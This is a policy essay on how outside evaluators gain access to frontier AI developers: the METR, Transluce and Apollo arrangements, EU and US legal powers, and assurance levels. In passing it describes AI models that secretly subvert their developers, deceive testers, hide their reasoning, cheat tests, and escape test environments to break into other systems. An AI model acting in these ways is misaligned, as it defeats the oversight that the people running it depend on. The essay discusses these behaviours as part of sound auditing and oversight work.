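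These promises left most of the details open. Later that month OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of the principles, the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal in computer security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw that criminals could exploit. The delay is less clearly justified for a finding that criminals can't use, such as poor record-keeping. A fixed deadline would at least stop a slow repair from postponing publication indefinitely.

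A week later, Apollo Research set out its own design in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In this design, a developer makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to prove or disprove them and publish the results. If the company claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, for example, evaluators could look for uses that it missed. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

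Tying each request to one of the developer's claims makes it easier to decide what access an evaluator needs, but it also gives the developer some influence over the result. A company that makes only narrow claims could pass every check while leaving its biggest risks unexamined, so evaluators need some freedom to look beyond those claims.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public for its decisions, but some of the evidence, such as details of its computing power and training, could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see that evidence and publish their conclusions.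 Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more of the terms:

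- METR's team can use internal tools at roughly the same level as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.
- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories agreed in advance. They include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are designed.
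- METR can describe the cuts publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it does not reveal what they contained.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the biggest banks. Those examiners also work alongside the bank's staff, but the law requires them to be there, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

The first major test came in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

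For this report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. The assessment may have had separate terms. Readers can't rely much on a promise about redaction unless they know which reports it covers.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It says the table and notes in the text cover every cut that mattered to its conclusions, but acknowledges that some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to hide.

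The assessment shows that access and publication are separate problems. METR saw important evidence that outsiders had never seen, but the public still saw very little of it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised a different concern about the arrangement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors

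OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they would assess the company's safeguards and monitoring, and its models' alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The table shows what each assessor would do, based on the assessors' own announcements and on passages from OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

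| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, documents and transcripts |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; some staff |
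| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which it trains a model by rewarding certain behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Use of its own software to analyse models inside OpenAI |

METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run and repeat its searches as it learns more. It also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent audit.

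#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce staff were due to start work in early December, without payment. OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. It must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce can use some of its own tests and tools. It can also ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

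Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can read the report first and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say whether the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one relying party can read everything, though it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

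The strictest rule is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. Apollo Research considers these models especially important to examine. If Transluce found that the internal model often deceived its testers, the committee would learn about it but the public would not.

In some cases, the rule might only delay reports. In contracts that OpenAI used in 2025, a model counted as "non-public" if OpenAI hadn't released it by the proposed publication date. Under a similar definition, Transluce could report on a model after its release. The report would still come too late for the period when the company was using the model internally, and some internal models may never be released.

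#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's assessment covers four claims. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's version of them:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning secret attempts to undermine their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. If a model were planning it, its reasoning would give it away.

Apollo Research intends to publish two reports, one on what training rewards and another on the remaining questions. OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, even when it is evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes "meta-transparency", the ability to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as essential.

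Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI staff tell the evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for two weeks in August. If Apollo Research has access to the monitoring records and finds the gap there, it can publish the finding. Otherwise it can ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can tell readers that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

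The rule has some merit. The engineer might have misremembered the dates, and staff may speak more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a public report. But the most important remarks may be about things nobody recorded, and OpenAI could then keep a true and embarrassing fact out of the report by declining to confirm it.

#### How the terms have changed since 2025

These conditions are looser in some ways than those OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit publications for OpenAI's written approval. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were confidential.

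A tester bound by such a contract might have been unable to say what it had not been allowed to see. Apollo Research and Transluce can now disclose this, and OpenAI has a right to request cuts but no longer approves the whole publication. OpenAI said in 2025 that it reviewed publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy check can prevent mistakes, but a developer that also approves the report can delay a finding by disputing it.

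### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the four assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

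Even Apollo Research, which can talk to some OpenAI employees, can only talk to those OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees may also be reluctant to report a problem once the company knows about the conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

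OpenAI has good reasons not to open all of Slack to assessors, since the messages may include personal matters and business secrets unrelated to safety. It could give them the channels used by the relevant teams, or let them search the rest for particular terms with a neutral person supervising. Either option would help assessors discover problems that no one had thought to tell them about, though it wouldn't be the same as working there.

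Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September. His reading seems fair. The assessors will probably learn a good deal, but "employee-like" is a poor description of access that excludes most employees and their messages.

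Evaluators should draw their own random sample of transcripts, even if security rules require them to read it on the developer's computers. Suppose a model tries to deceive its testers in one of every 10,000 transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. These odds don't apply if the developer picks the transcripts, because it might leave out the worst ones, perhaps by accident.

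### Apollo Research's dispute with OpenAI

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

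According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that the statement was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

Chen's word "initial" could explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages, so it may have expected to begin with a small part and add more later. But in its November announcement, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, as well as monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. One part of one model's training would be much less than that, and although the word "selected" lets OpenAI limit what it shares, it hardly justifies reducing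 several models to one.

If Meinke's description is right, Apollo Research could at most test the first of its four claims, and only for that part of the training. It could not tell whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because that happens outside that part of the training. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly concluded that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had announced.

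As of 5 December the talks were continuing, so Apollo Research may still get more access. It has the right to explain its limits, and doing so early might persuade OpenAI to provide more. Waiting for the final report would avoid a quarrel, but by then the four months would be over. Chen's reaction suggests that a developer may resent early criticism, which an evaluator hoping for a second invitation has to consider.

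### When employees talk to evaluators

Company staff also need to know what they can share. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Part of the dispute was about their dealings with outside organisations. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing. They say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required and were not the source of a leak to the news site The Information. According to their letter, Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them, and close communication with outsiders was essential to the investigation. Balesni worked with outsiders on industry-wide commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.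 He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang says she had been given access to an executive's email for recruitment work, had asked for that access to be removed, and reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo being shared, and says that nobody had put this allegation to them.

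The letter gives only one side, and it does not settle whether any of them broke a rule. Whether or not they did, Korbak and colleagues argue that employees who don't know what they may share are safest telling evaluators nothing. They asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and warned it not to use the dismissals as a reason to give auditors less access.

Employees on a list of approved contacts know they can talk, but everyone else may take the list as a sign to keep quiet. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues seems better for finding unexpected problems, though staff would still need to know which subjects are off limits. Evaluators could keep a record of what they ask for, so that an employee who answers an approved question can later prove it was approved.

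### Who sets the rules and who settles disputes?

The practical arrangements inside OpenAI resemble a source code review, with vetted visitors, company equipment and a check on what leaves. OpenAI also has protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which serve a similar purpose to the patent bar. The main difference is who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | What happens in a dispute |
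|---|---|---|
| Source code review | A judge, often after the two sides propose terms | The judge decides |
| Clean team | Both companies, within competition law | The companies negotiate; regulators or courts can act if they break the law |
| Two-team reverse engineering | The company that wants to imitate the product | A court decides if the owner sues |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic can require some cuts; METR can publicly call them unjustified |
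| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement; OpenAI decides on further access | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

In a lawsuit, either side can ask the judge to overrule the other. Under the northern California model order, a company that labels a document confidential has to justify the label if the other side challenges it. A company that objects to an expert has to explain why, and cannot simply keep the expert out.

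At OpenAI, Transluce has to persuade the company to grant more access. If talking to executives does not resolve a disagreement, Transluce can take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the full report, so it can compare a proposed cut with the original text. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but its members sit on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. They may take safety seriously and still worry about how publication would affect the company.

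Merging companies that use a clean team also have no judge supervising them day to day. They can manage without one because both want the deal and either can walk away. An evaluator can also walk away, but it then loses the access it came for, while the developer can invite another evaluator or carry on without an audit. Transluce isn't taking OpenAI's money, which makes leaving easier, though it still hopes to return in 2027 for a more complete assessment.

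Evaluators and developers could agree by contract to give an arbitrator the judge's role. They would choose the arbitrator before the work starts and let that person see the disputed material under a duty of confidentiality. The developer would have to explain why it needed to cut part of a report or refuse access, and the arbitrator would decide within, say, ten days. Ten days is nearly a quarter of a six-week assessment, so requests for access would need a faster decision than cuts to a report.

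The arbitrator could have helped in Apollo Research's dispute by comparing the access on offer with the agreement. But an arbitrator can enforce only what a developer has agreed to. If a developer has promised "selected" models without specifying a number, it may be within its rights to provide only one. Evaluators should write down the models, training stages and records they need for each claim before their staff start work on site.

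## Can the law require developers to open their models to auditors?

Under a voluntary arrangement, an arbitrator can hold a developer only to the promises it chose to make, so the developer can refuse an auditor's request and release the model anyway. A legal duty removes that option, or at least penalizes the developer for using it. The European Union has had the power to demand access to models since August 2026, and three proposals in the US Congress would create a similar power.

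Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with a turnover of $40 billion thinks giving an auditor full access adds a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it $30 billion. The expected loss is $300 million, so without a fine the developer would refuse unless the audit would bring in more than that in business. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing access, which here comes to $1.2 billion, so the developer would do better to open its model. But if it knows about a fault that would cost it $2 billion in sales once the auditor found it, paying the fine is cheaper. Fines therefore work worst on the companies that most need an audit, and a regulator also needs the power to stop a release.

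A badly drafted law could make theft of a model's weights more likely. If it made developers send their weights to ten regulators, and thieves had a 1% chance each year of breaking into each one, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10% a year. The law could avoid creating these extra copies by having inspectors examine the model on the developer's own computers.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

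Regulators have received trade secrets for decades, and the main American case on what they may do with them is about pesticides. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States needs permission from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and must submit test data on the product's effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data.

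The law let the EPA consider one company's data when a competitor applied to sell a similar product, which saved the competitor the cost of its own tests. It also let the EPA publish some of the data. Monsanto sued over both. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is valuable because others don't know it, so the government can destroy that property by disclosing it, without physically taking anything.

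Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on what the law had promised when it submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Is later use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it breaks that promise and destroys the data's value |
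| From 1 October 1978 | Published rules on what the EPA could use and disclose | No |

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data and thought that publishing it would be a taking too.

The 1978 rules gave a company ten years of exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient. Competitors could rely on that data after the ten years, and on other data without that wait, but they had to offer compensation until 15 years after the company submitted the data. The public could see results on health and safety but generally not how the company made the product. The Court treated this as a fair exchange, because Monsanto knew the terms and could have chosen not to sell the pesticide in the United States.

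Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not get a court to stop the EPA in advance. It had to let the EPA use the data, then claim from the government any loss that the competitor's payment did not cover.

### What the case means for AI audits

Monsanto objected to the EPA sharing its data, not to the agency's scientists reading it. An auditor who examines a model in confidence is in much the same position as those scientists. So a law that requires developers to give auditors access, and auditors to keep what they learn secret, should survive a claim like Monsanto's fairly easily. Publishing a training method, or letting a competitor use it, would be much closer to what Monsanto complained about.

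The table also suggests that Congress should set the terms before developers hand anything over. If a regulator promises secrecy and a later law makes it publish the same material, the government could owe the developer the value of the secret, which might be billions of dollars for a leading model.

It is less clear whether a developer makes the same voluntary exchange as a pesticide company. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins, which are ordinary produce, as a special benefit that the government could demand something in return for. The Court said *Monsanto* was different because pesticides are hazardous. A government defending an AI law would argue that a model that can help someone make a virus more dangerous is hazardous too. That argument is harder to make for models that a company uses only internally, since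 the company is not asking for permission to sell anything.

The pesticide rules are also a useful precedent because they separate a product's effects from its recipe. An AI law could similarly let the public see how well a model's safeguards worked while keeping the training method secret. But the two overlap more in AI. For example, a training method that taught a model to hide its reasoning would itself be a safety finding.

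### The European Union's powers

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can ask developers of general-purpose models such as Gemini or Claude for information. It can request the documents that the law requires them to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they are following the law.

If that isn't enough, the Commission can use Article 92 to evaluate the model itself. It can also use the article to investigate "systemic risks", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons, set a deadline and state the possible fine.

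*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what the Commission can ask developers for, including the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. This goes further than the "employee-like" access that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised evaluators, because a developer that refuses the Commission can be fined.

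Auditors who test a model through a developer's interface risk having the developer record their tests. The rules also address this by letting the Commission make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to keep them confidential. A developer that secretly kept copies anyway would be breaking the law as well as a contract, though the Commission might still find it hard to detect the copying.

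The list doesn't include training data or conversations with staff, but it gives only examples. The Commission could ask for information about the data under Article 91, though it might receive a written description when an auditor would want to search the data itself.

The bigger gap may be in how the act covers models that a company uses only internally. Its rules mostly apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, and its introductory text suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside them. Apollo Research thinks some of the worst dangers could arise while only the company's staff are using a model, which is when the Commission's power may be weakest.

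#### Keeping what the experts learn secret

Article 78 of the act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary for their work, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The July rules extend these duties to the independent experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider how well that person or organisation can protect information.

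The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, but it has no veto. The Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it counts against many of the people with the most experience. METR, for instance, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for expertise.

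If the Commission proposes a fine, the developer has a right to see the evidence against it, which might include the auditor's test questions. The Commission can show unredacted documents to a small group of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them on to the developer. It can also require them to read the documents at the Commission's offices. This lets the developer challenge a test without learning how to pass it, and is similar to how source code is reviewed in American lawsuits.

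During such proceedings, the Commission also decides what counts as a secret. It can make a company justify each confidentiality claim and provide a short public description of each passage it wants to remove. If the Commission disagrees, it can disclose the passage after giving the company at least a week's notice. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, the evaluator can complain about a cut but can't reverse it.

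#### The code of practice

The Commission's power applies to particular investigations. For routine audits, the EU relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they follow the act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified outside evaluators test those models for systemic risks. A developer can skip this if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must have looked early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and must treat the missing test as a source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

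The evaluators need good security and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access for research after a model's release, including access to its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against those evaluators if they follow certain rules. A developer can delay publication of a finding for at most 30 working days, unless publishing it would seriously increase the risk. OpenAI's principle that it should have time to fix problems had no fixed limit, and this rule addresses that weakness.

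#### Has the Commission used its power?

Article 92 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the law. The July rules came into force later in August. By early December, only four months after Article 92 took effect, the Commission does not appear to have publicly demanded access to any model. The power may already have some effect if developers offer more in private to avoid a formal demand. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission can find suitable experts, or how long a developer could delay them by going to court.

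### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish information, but neither gives an auditor a right of access. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

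Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the state keeps these summaries out of public records.

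The developer can remove information from its published documents when that is needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the original for five years.

Suppose a developer's risk assessment says that its filters missed 3% of the most dangerous virology papers. The developer could replace the figure with a note saying that it removed details of its safeguards because they would help attackers. That reason is plausible, but readers can't tell whether the figure was 3% or 30%. The state could investigate and ask for the original, but no independent party checks the redaction before publication.

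New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's law closely, and it also lets developers redact trade secrets. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both laws use revenue to decide which developers count as large.

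### The proposals in Congress

Federal oversight is still formally voluntary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. In early December, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But the accord behind this deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor.

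The three main bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who examines the model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |
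| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it |

None of these bills had become law by early December, and SAFE AI and MONITOR were only days old. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest but criticise its timetable. Emergency orders to stop a model would be available almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

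The original version of FRONTIER, from July, shows how a system of private auditors might work. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would have required an annual independent audit of any developer with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. An earlier draft would have required auditors to hold a licence. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have run the licensing system and received $100 million a year for all its work. Licensing gives auditors a strong reason to protect secrets, because an auditor that leaked one could lose its business. It could also protect auditors from developers, if the regulator rather than the developer decided which auditors were good enough.

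The choice between private and government evaluators affects how a leak would be punished. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, a government employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The act does not ordinarily cover a private auditor's staff, who might face only a lawsuit under their confidentiality agreement. If Congress chooses private auditors, it could extend the criminal penalty to them.

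Government evaluators have a different weakness, because a government may want the secrets for its own purposes. An intelligence agency would be interested in a model unusually good at hacking, and a politician might want to know which company is ahead. A law could forbid the regulator from passing on what its evaluators learn, except to deal with a safety risk. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" under SAFE AI, but does not mention trade secrets.

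### Should the law compel access?

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI two months later illustrates this, whichever side is right about the original terms. Apollo Research could complain in public, but it could not get the access it wanted without OpenAI's consent.

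A legal requirement would also make refusals easier to interpret. Suppose ten developers turn down a deep audit. Nine want to protect their training methods, and one is hiding a dangerous test result. Outsiders see ten refusals with the same explanation and can't tell which developer to worry about. If the law requires everyone to take part, the nine have little reason to hold out, and a developer that still refuses will attract suspicion. Careful companies would also no longer be the only ones risking their secrets.

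One objection is that auditors don't yet know how to do what such laws would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules because its audits and risk evaluations rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". If Congress wrote today's tests into law, developers might spend years passing tests that new models could recognise and cheat on. There may also be too few qualified auditors, particularly if those who have recently worked for developers don't count as independent.

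This is a good argument against fixed pass marks, but a weaker one against access. An auditor doesn't need a finished method to read a model's reasoning or compare it with and without safeguards, and methods will improve faster if more auditors can try them on the best models. Congress could require access now and let a regulator add standards later. The revised FRONTIER Act comes closest, though without binding standards its effect would depend heavily on what the public and the regulator do with the findings.

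Requiring access by law might also make developers less helpful. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, but a company forced to admit inspectors may send every question through its lawyers and hand over only what the law lists. Legal protection for employees who speak to auditors would help, but it can't make them volunteer their doubts. The law should probably set a minimum level of access and leave developers free to offer more. That minimum should include a version of the model without safeguards, its raw reasoning, and a way to check which model the auditor is testing.

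## How can outsiders trust a verdict whose evidence stays secret?

A law can get an auditor into a company, but most people who rely on the audit will still see only a report. Like Arrow's buyer, they have to judge what its conclusion is worth without seeing the evidence. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this themselves, and Holz writes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify it.

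A reader can judge an audit by the auditor's record, if there is one, much as Arrow's buyer could judge by past averages. Suppose 100 models have filters against dangerous requests, and 20 of the filters are weak. A careful auditor catches 80% of the weak filters and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. It passes 4 weak filters and 76 good ones, so a filter it approves has a 5% chance of being weak.

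A careless auditor that catches only 30% of the weak filters could publish the same report as a careful one. It passes 14 weak filters along with the same 76 good ones, so a filter it approves has a 16% chance of being weak, not much lower than the 20% a reader would have assumed without any audit.

### Reading a report with the evidence removed

Suppose an auditor reports that it tested a model's filters for four weeks. It writes that the filters blocked most requests for help making a virus more dangerous, and it concludes that they work. The developer has removed the exact share of requests blocked and the methods that got past the filters. The auditor adds that these cuts do not affect its conclusion.

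A reader can infer that:

- the auditor tested this version of the model and will put its name to the conclusion
- some requests got through, since there were successful methods to remove
- the auditor has read the missing passages and does not think they contradict the verdict.

A reader cannot infer:

- how often the filters fail, because "most" could mean 70% or 99.9%, which is the difference between 3,000 and 10 successes in 10,000 attempts
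- how hard the auditor tried, or whether a more skilled attacker would do better
- whether the filters still work, since the developer may have changed them
- whether the company's other models have equally good filters
- whether the cuts protect the public or spare the developer embarrassment.

The developer could fill the first gap by publishing a range, such as "between 95% and 99%". A customer would learn much more from that than from "most", and it would help an attacker very little.

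### How much does an audit take on trust?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much it assumed. The costs are loose estimates, and the last column gives the group's view as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
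| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That its monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

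At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through an API and reads a limited set of documents. At AAL-2, it also repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that customers are getting the model it audited. At AAL-3, it can examine anything in the company. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty. It involves several separate teams, hardware checks, and unannounced inspections.

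Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, mainly because an auditor at these levels has to know that nothing important is missing. An act as small as switching off a safety feature or carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick can matter a great deal.

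To rule out secret models, the auditor would also have to account for how the company used its computing power. If a company has 100,000 chips and can explain 97% of their use over a year, the unexplained 3% is equivalent to 3,000 chips running all year, which could train a sizeable model.

The auditor also has to keep watching, because the company can change a system in moments. Much of what the auditor needs to watch is what the company most wants to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining technical monitoring with simpler methods, such as rewarding employees who report hidden computing.

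The levels make a reassuring verdict easier to interpret. If an AAL-1 audit finds no evidence of a problem, the company may still have hidden one. Transluce's six-week assessment of selected models at OpenAI has roughly the length and scope of AAL-1, even though the staff work on site. But Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and give no error rates, so a reader knows that AAL-2 should catch more than AAL-1 but not how much more.

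### What should the report disclose?

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, its assurance level, the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. The auditor should also list what it did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disagreements about redactions.

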